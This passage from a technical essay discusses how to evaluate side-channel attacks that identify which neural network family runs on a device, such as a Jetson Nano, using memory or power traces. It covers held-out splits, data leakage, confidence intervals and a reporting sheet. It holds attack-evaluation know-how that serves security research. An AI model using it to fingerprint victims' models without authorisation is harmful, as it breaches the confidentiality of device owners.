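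Models also change less often than web pages. Juarez and colleagues found that recordings of Google's home page fell into two groups within three days because Google had added a Valentine's Day drawing. A finished model keeps its architecture until someone replaces it. Drivers and serving software still change, so training traces become outdated, but probably over months rather than days.

The biggest difference between fingerprinting websites and fingerprinting models on a device is the access the attacker needs. A network eavesdropper can watch thousands of people at once, so Perry's argument about false accusations applies in full. Someone who reads a device's memory use or power draw usually has to run software on that device or be physically close to it. That limits the attack to a few machines, which the attacker has probably chosen for a reason. The attacker can also look up the hardware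 and software of those machines and retrain to match, which Juarez and colleagues considered hard to do for Tor users. Methods that identify models from encrypted network traffic don't need access to the device, so the website results are a much closer guide to how they will perform.

Website fingerprinting is easier than model fingerprinting in one respect, because Tor Browser discourages customization so that its users look alike. Wang relies on this to justify collecting all the training and test traces on one computer. AI software has no such policy. Two companies can run the same model with different frameworks, number formats and power limits, and neither has a reason to make its traces resemble the other's.

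Model fingerprinting also has no equivalent yet of the exit-relay experiment. Patwari and colleagues, Chaudhuri and colleagues, and Arefin and Serwadda all ran the models themselves, much as earlier researchers loaded web pages with automated browsers. If the Tor results carry over, a classifier trained that way could do much worse on devices in ordinary use. A manufacturer with cameras in the field could test this, because it knows which model each camera runs and can label the traces accordingly.

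## Designing a test that drops the assumptions one by one and together

Until researchers can record AI models on machines in ordinary use, the best evidence will come from laboratory tests that deliberately remove the closed-world assumptions. The tester first settles the attacker's goal, chooses what to keep out of training, and limits the training data to what the attacker could get. These choices come before any measurement because a researcher who has seen the scores can easily drift towards the goal or data split that makes the attack look good. The tester then measures a closed-world baseline, removes each assumption alone, and finally removes several at once.

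### Fix the goal

An attack's goal determines which answers count as right. In the survey by Horváth and colleagues, five of the twelve attacks that recover only an architecture rank known candidates, while most of the others work out the types and number of layers. Unknown families are a serious problem for attacks that rank candidates, but an attack that recovers layers could in principle describe a network that isn't on any list.

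Before recording anything, the tester should write down the labels, the main score, the conditions to test and the lowest score that would be useful to the attacker. An attacker who surveys thousands of machines, for example, needs a far lower false acceptance rate than one who only wants to choose substitute models for adversarial images.

### Choose what to hold out

To hold something out is to keep all of its traces out of the training data. Five things are worth considering.

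| Held out | Example | What the score then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recording session | Train on Monday's traces, test on Thursday's | The same machine at another time |
| Device | Train on one Jetson Nano, test on a second | The victim's own unit |
| Variant | Train on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, test on ResNet-34 | New members of known families |
| Family | Leave out every DenseNet | The ability to decline |
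| Background load | Train beside an encryption program, test beside a video encoder | Programs the attacker didn't expect |

None of these tests can replace another. Testing the same Nano on a new day, for example, gives no information about a second Nano. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, describes each split by the object whose data all stay on one side of it, without ranking the splits from easy to strict. Fingerprinting papers could do the same by writing "split by variant, same board, same week", which is much more informative than "held-out test set".

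How traffic is divided into training and test sets can affect the result more than the choice of classifier. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) used the same model and code throughout to identify types of online service from encrypted traffic. Their first data set consists of 75 recordings, each of a single app. When they divided the traffic at random, pieces of the same recording ended up in both the training and test sets, and the model reached a macro F1 of 0.992. When they kept each recording in one set, it reached 0.567. Part of that drop occurred because some apps have only one or two recordings, so the stricter split sometimes removed an app from training entirely.

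The results were different on the second data set, a month of traffic from a national research network. Holding out days, later dates or individual users left the score at 0.78, the same as a random split, but holding out servers lowered it to 0.59. A test that held out only days would have looked strict but removed none of the inflation.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a check that takes seconds and helps show what to hold out. The tester trains a simple decision tree on a single detail that should be irrelevant, such as the number of the recording. In the first data set, this tree scored 0.983 under a random split without using the traffic. In a side-channel study, the tester could try the session, the position in the recording order, the starting temperature and the length of the trace. With eight equally common families, a tree that scores well above the chance level of 12.5% on one of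 these details reveals a shortcut. The method can only check details that somebody wrote down, and it has been tried on only two data sets.

Gargiulo and Kulp's work on identifying AI workloads for governance is a good example of testing on held-out groups. Their main accuracy figure comes from models absent from the training data, though on a single GPU.

### Train only on what the attacker could have

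If the attacker can buy a Nano but can't profile the victim's, the training traces should come from one unit and the test traces from another. Retraining should likewise rely only on what the attacker could know. Training a classifier on traces recorded with the victim's background programs running is realistic only if the attacker could find out what those programs are.

The tester should also run the families in random order. If every ResNet runs on Monday and every VGG on Tuesday, anything that changed overnight will help to separate them. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* gives an example of this kind of problem from malware detection, where harmless Android apps tend to come from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. A detector trained and tested on this mixture caught 96.4% of the malware, but with apps from Google's store alone, it caught 84.6%.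 Accuracy barely reflected this drop, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the experiment with mixed stores, the web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app.

Preprocessing can also leak some information about the test traces into the training traces, for example if the tester rescales traces using the highest and lowest readings in the whole data set. Patwari and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each trace with its own highest and lowest readings.

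The remaining data should go into three groups: a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that nobody uses until the settings are final.

### Measure the baseline, then change one thing

The baseline should use a new session on the training device and contain the same families as the later tests. In the Jetson study, the test on seen variants covers eight families and the test on unseen variants covers five. The drop from 99% to 87.2% therefore reflects both the unseen variants and the different set of families. Recalculating the first score for the same five families would separate the two effects without new recordings.

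The tester then changes one condition and runs the fixed classifier on the new traces, then retrains a copy on separate traces from the new condition and tests it on the same test traces. The fixed classifier's score is what an unprepared attacker would get. The retrained classifier's score indicates whether the traces still contain enough information to tell the families apart. If both scores are low, the new condition has probably hidden the signal, at least from that type of classifier.

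### Why the losses don't add up

A real victim may break several assumptions at once. For example, a camera might run a slightly modified ResNet alongside other processes, which combines an unseen variant with background activity. The Jetson study includes that combination. The table gives losses in percentage points from the 99% baseline.

| Background load | Load alone | Unseen variants alone | Sum | Actual loss with both |
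|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 12.6 | 11.8 | 24.4 | 29.4 |
| 50 MB | 56.4 | 11.8 | 68.2 | 60.4 |
| 100 MB | 82.1 | 11.8 | 93.9 | 77.6 |

At 10 MB, background activity and an unfamiliar design together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Each change may reduce the right family's lead over the next one. Suppose that lead is 10 points on a quiet trace of a familiar model, and each change takes away 6. Either change alone leaves the right family 4 points ahead, but both together put it 2 points behind, so the classifier picks the wrong family.

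At the heavier loads, the sum of the separate losses overestimates the combined loss. A trace that is already misclassified because of the background program can't be misclassified a second time, and even guessing gets some traces right. At 100 MB, adding the losses would predict an accuracy of 5%, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence for the first effect is weaker than for the second. If the noisy tests were as large as the quiet ones and all the traces were independent, the extra 5 points at 10 MB would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The 16-point gap at 100 MB is far outside its margin. The two tests also have different mixes of families, which affects every row.

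The accuracy lost by dropping one assumption depends on which others have also been dropped. The 10 MB load lowers accuracy by 12.6 points on seen variants and 17.6 on unseen ones, while the 50 MB load lowers it by 56.4 and 48.6. Reviewers therefore can't estimate accuracy in realistic conditions by subtracting published losses one after another from a published baseline.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because five assumptions that can each hold or fail give 32 combinations. Twelve tests would cover the most useful ones: a baseline where all five assumptions hold, five tests that each drop one assumption, one that drops all five, and five that each drop all but one. The last five show which piece of knowledge would help a realistic attacker most. For instance, learning the victim's exact device may help little if an unknown background program is still disrupting the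 traces.

### Errors that inflate the result

A careful plan can still fail because of data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the classifier beforehand. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes eight types. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of 30 papers from leading security conferences, 57% clearly had a problem of this kind, and 47% tested their systems only in a laboratory without discussing the practical limits.

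A random split can put near-identical traces in both the training and test sets, and this is hard to notice because no trace appears twice. A hundred runs of one program on one afternoon may share a starting temperature, a set of background services and a half-full disk. Patwari and colleagues don't report whether they kept runs from one session on the same side of the split. A tester can look for the problem by splitting by session instead and checking whether the score falls.

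However, the overall score may not show the effect of a random split. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of attacks on internet-connected devices, a random split raised the share of attacks detected from 79.7% to 93.7% with one set of measurements, while macro F1 stayed at 88%. The tester should therefore compare the two splits family by family.

When researchers choose settings on the test data, the paper usually mentions training and test sets but no validation set, and reports the best setting they tried. The eight-second window in the Jetson study is a mild case of this. Cross-validation alone doesn't solve the problem. *Dos and Don'ts* counts it as leakage when researchers tune their settings by cross-validation on the final test set and then report the same scores. A separate validation set prevents this.

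The best fold is easy to spot if the paper also gives the average. With five folds of 160 independent traces and a true accuracy of 89%, chance alone would raise the best fold's score to about 92% on average. The best fold in the language-model test by Chaudhuri and colleagues scored 95%, so their folds may also have differed in some other way, such as how well training went in each.

Unknown workloads can leak into the tuning data through the rejection threshold. Suppose a tester records a video encoder and a spreadsheet, uses half the traces to set the threshold, and uses the other half to measure false acceptances. The threshold is then tuned to those two programs, so the second half doesn't test how the classifier handles unknown programs. A third program would probably produce more false acceptances. A tester can detect this leak by checking whether the same program names appear in both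 halves. Shuvo and colleagues avoided it in their 5G study by setting the threshold from known families only. Testers who tune on unknown examples should split them by program or family, never by trace.

If the validation data leaves out unknown workloads, the classifier is chosen purely by its closed-world score, which could favor one that is bad at rejecting unknown workloads. Sharma and colleagues found that the better their system separated known classes, the worse it was at rejecting unknown ones, with a correlation of −0.88.

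### How many independent observations are there?

A score from a limited number of traces is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for tests of language models, and they work equally well for fingerprinting. For an accuracy p on n independent traces,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

An accuracy of 95% on 160 traces has a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives an interval of 91.6% to 98.4%. This simple version is unreliable when the score is close to 100%. The Wilson interval handles high scores better:

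(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for the highlighted 95% runs from about 90% to 97%. Neither formula corrects for picking the best of five folds. The average of 89%, which uses all 800 traces, has an interval of about 87% to 91%, so the 95% lies well outside it.

The main weakness of such a test is that its results may not be independent. Miller explains that when results come in groups, the standard error must account for how similar the results are within each group. If every result in a group is the same, the group counts as one observation. In a reading test where many questions shared a passage, this correction tripled the standard error.

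The Jetson figure for unseen variants, 87.2%, comes from 500 traces. If they were independent, the interval would be 84% to 90%. But the traces come from only eight variants, and a classifier that mistakes one run of DenseNet-161 for Inception will probably do the same with the next run. The grouped version of the formula is

standard error = √(sum over variants of (share of traces × (accuracy on that variant − overall accuracy))²)

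The paper doesn't give an accuracy for each variant in its text, so the ones used here are invented to match its total. The two DenseNets score 45% and 50%, the two ResNets 96% and 92%, the two VGGs 98% and 99%, and SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet 98% each. The standard error is then 6.7 points, compared with 1.5 if the traces were independent, and the interval runs from about 74% to 100%. In the extreme case, where each variant counts as a single observation, the Wilson interval is 53% to 98%.

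Recording the same eight variants ten times as often would reduce the 1.5 to 0.5 but wouldn't change the 6.7. With accuracies this uneven, getting a margin of 5 points would take about 80 variants. Testers who can't find that many published variants could build more by changing the number of layers, though these might not resemble the models people run.

The independent unit depends on the claim. It is a Nano if the claim is about other Nanos, and a different program if the claim is about background programs in general. Patwari and colleagues used only one background program, and no formula can produce an interval from a single unit.

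Comparing two classifiers is easier. Miller recommends testing both on the same items and calculating the difference item by item, because both tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose a fixed classifier scores 80% and a retrained one 84% on the same 500 traces. If the tester ignores the pairing, the 4-point difference has a margin of 4.8 points, so it could be chance. If the two classifiers' results have a correlation of 0.5, the paired calculation reduces the margin to 3.4 points. If the traces are not independent of one another, the tester still has to group the differences by variant.

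### A one-page report

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" explaining why their results are free of each type of leakage. They tested the idea on studies that predict civil wars. The sheets would have made every error they found there detectable, even though readers could not have detected any of them from the papers.

A similar sheet for fingerprinting fits on a page. The first part, filled in here for the Jetson study, describes the set-up. A dash means the paper doesn't report the item.

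| Set-up | Jetson study |
|---|---|
| Goal | Name the family of the image model that is running |
| Access | Software on the victim's device, without administrator rights |
| Labels and chance level | 8 equally common families, 12.5% |
| Training data | 2,560 traces of 12 models on a Nano |
| Unit kept on one side of the baseline split | Single traces; grouping by session — |
| Data used to choose the window length | The test traces |
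| Rule for declining to answer | — |

The second part lists the results, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper reports the number of traces. "n/a" marks a test that would make no sense.

| Condition | Independent units | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world baseline | 12 models, 640 traces | 99% (98–99.5%) | n/a |
| New session | — | — | — |
| Second Nano | — | — | — |
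| Other board types | 2 types | — | 98.5% (NX), 98.9% (TX2) |
| Background load of 10, 50 and 100 MB | 1 program | 86.4%, 42.6%, 16.9% | — |
| Small images and new output layer | 1 image collection | 71.7% | — |
| TensorFlow, four families | 5 models | — | 99.1% |
| Unseen variants | 8 variants, 500 traces | 87.2% (84–90% by trace, 53–98% by variant) | n/a |
| Unknown families, share rejected | — | — | — |
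| Non-AI programs, share rejected | — | — | — |
| Unseen variants with 10, 50 and 100 MB load | 8 variants, 1 program | 69.6%, 38.6%, 21.4% | — |
| Unseen variants with small images | 8 variants | 82.4% | — |
| Unseen variants on other board types | 8 variants, 2 types | — | 79.8% (NX), 95.6% (TX2) |
| All assumptions dropped | — | — | — |
| Precision at a stated base rate | — | — | — |

Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. The row for unknown families needs no new recordings, because the researchers could train eight classifiers, leave a different family out of each, and count how often each one rejects the missing family. That would also supply the false acceptance rate needed to calculate precision. They could run a memory-only version of the Nano classifier on the traces they already have from the other two boards, after matching the sampling interval and window length. Recording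 another 640 traces on a second Nano would take about an hour and a half. The row with every assumption dropped would take the most work, because it requires a different unit running its normal software alongside models the attacker has never profiled.
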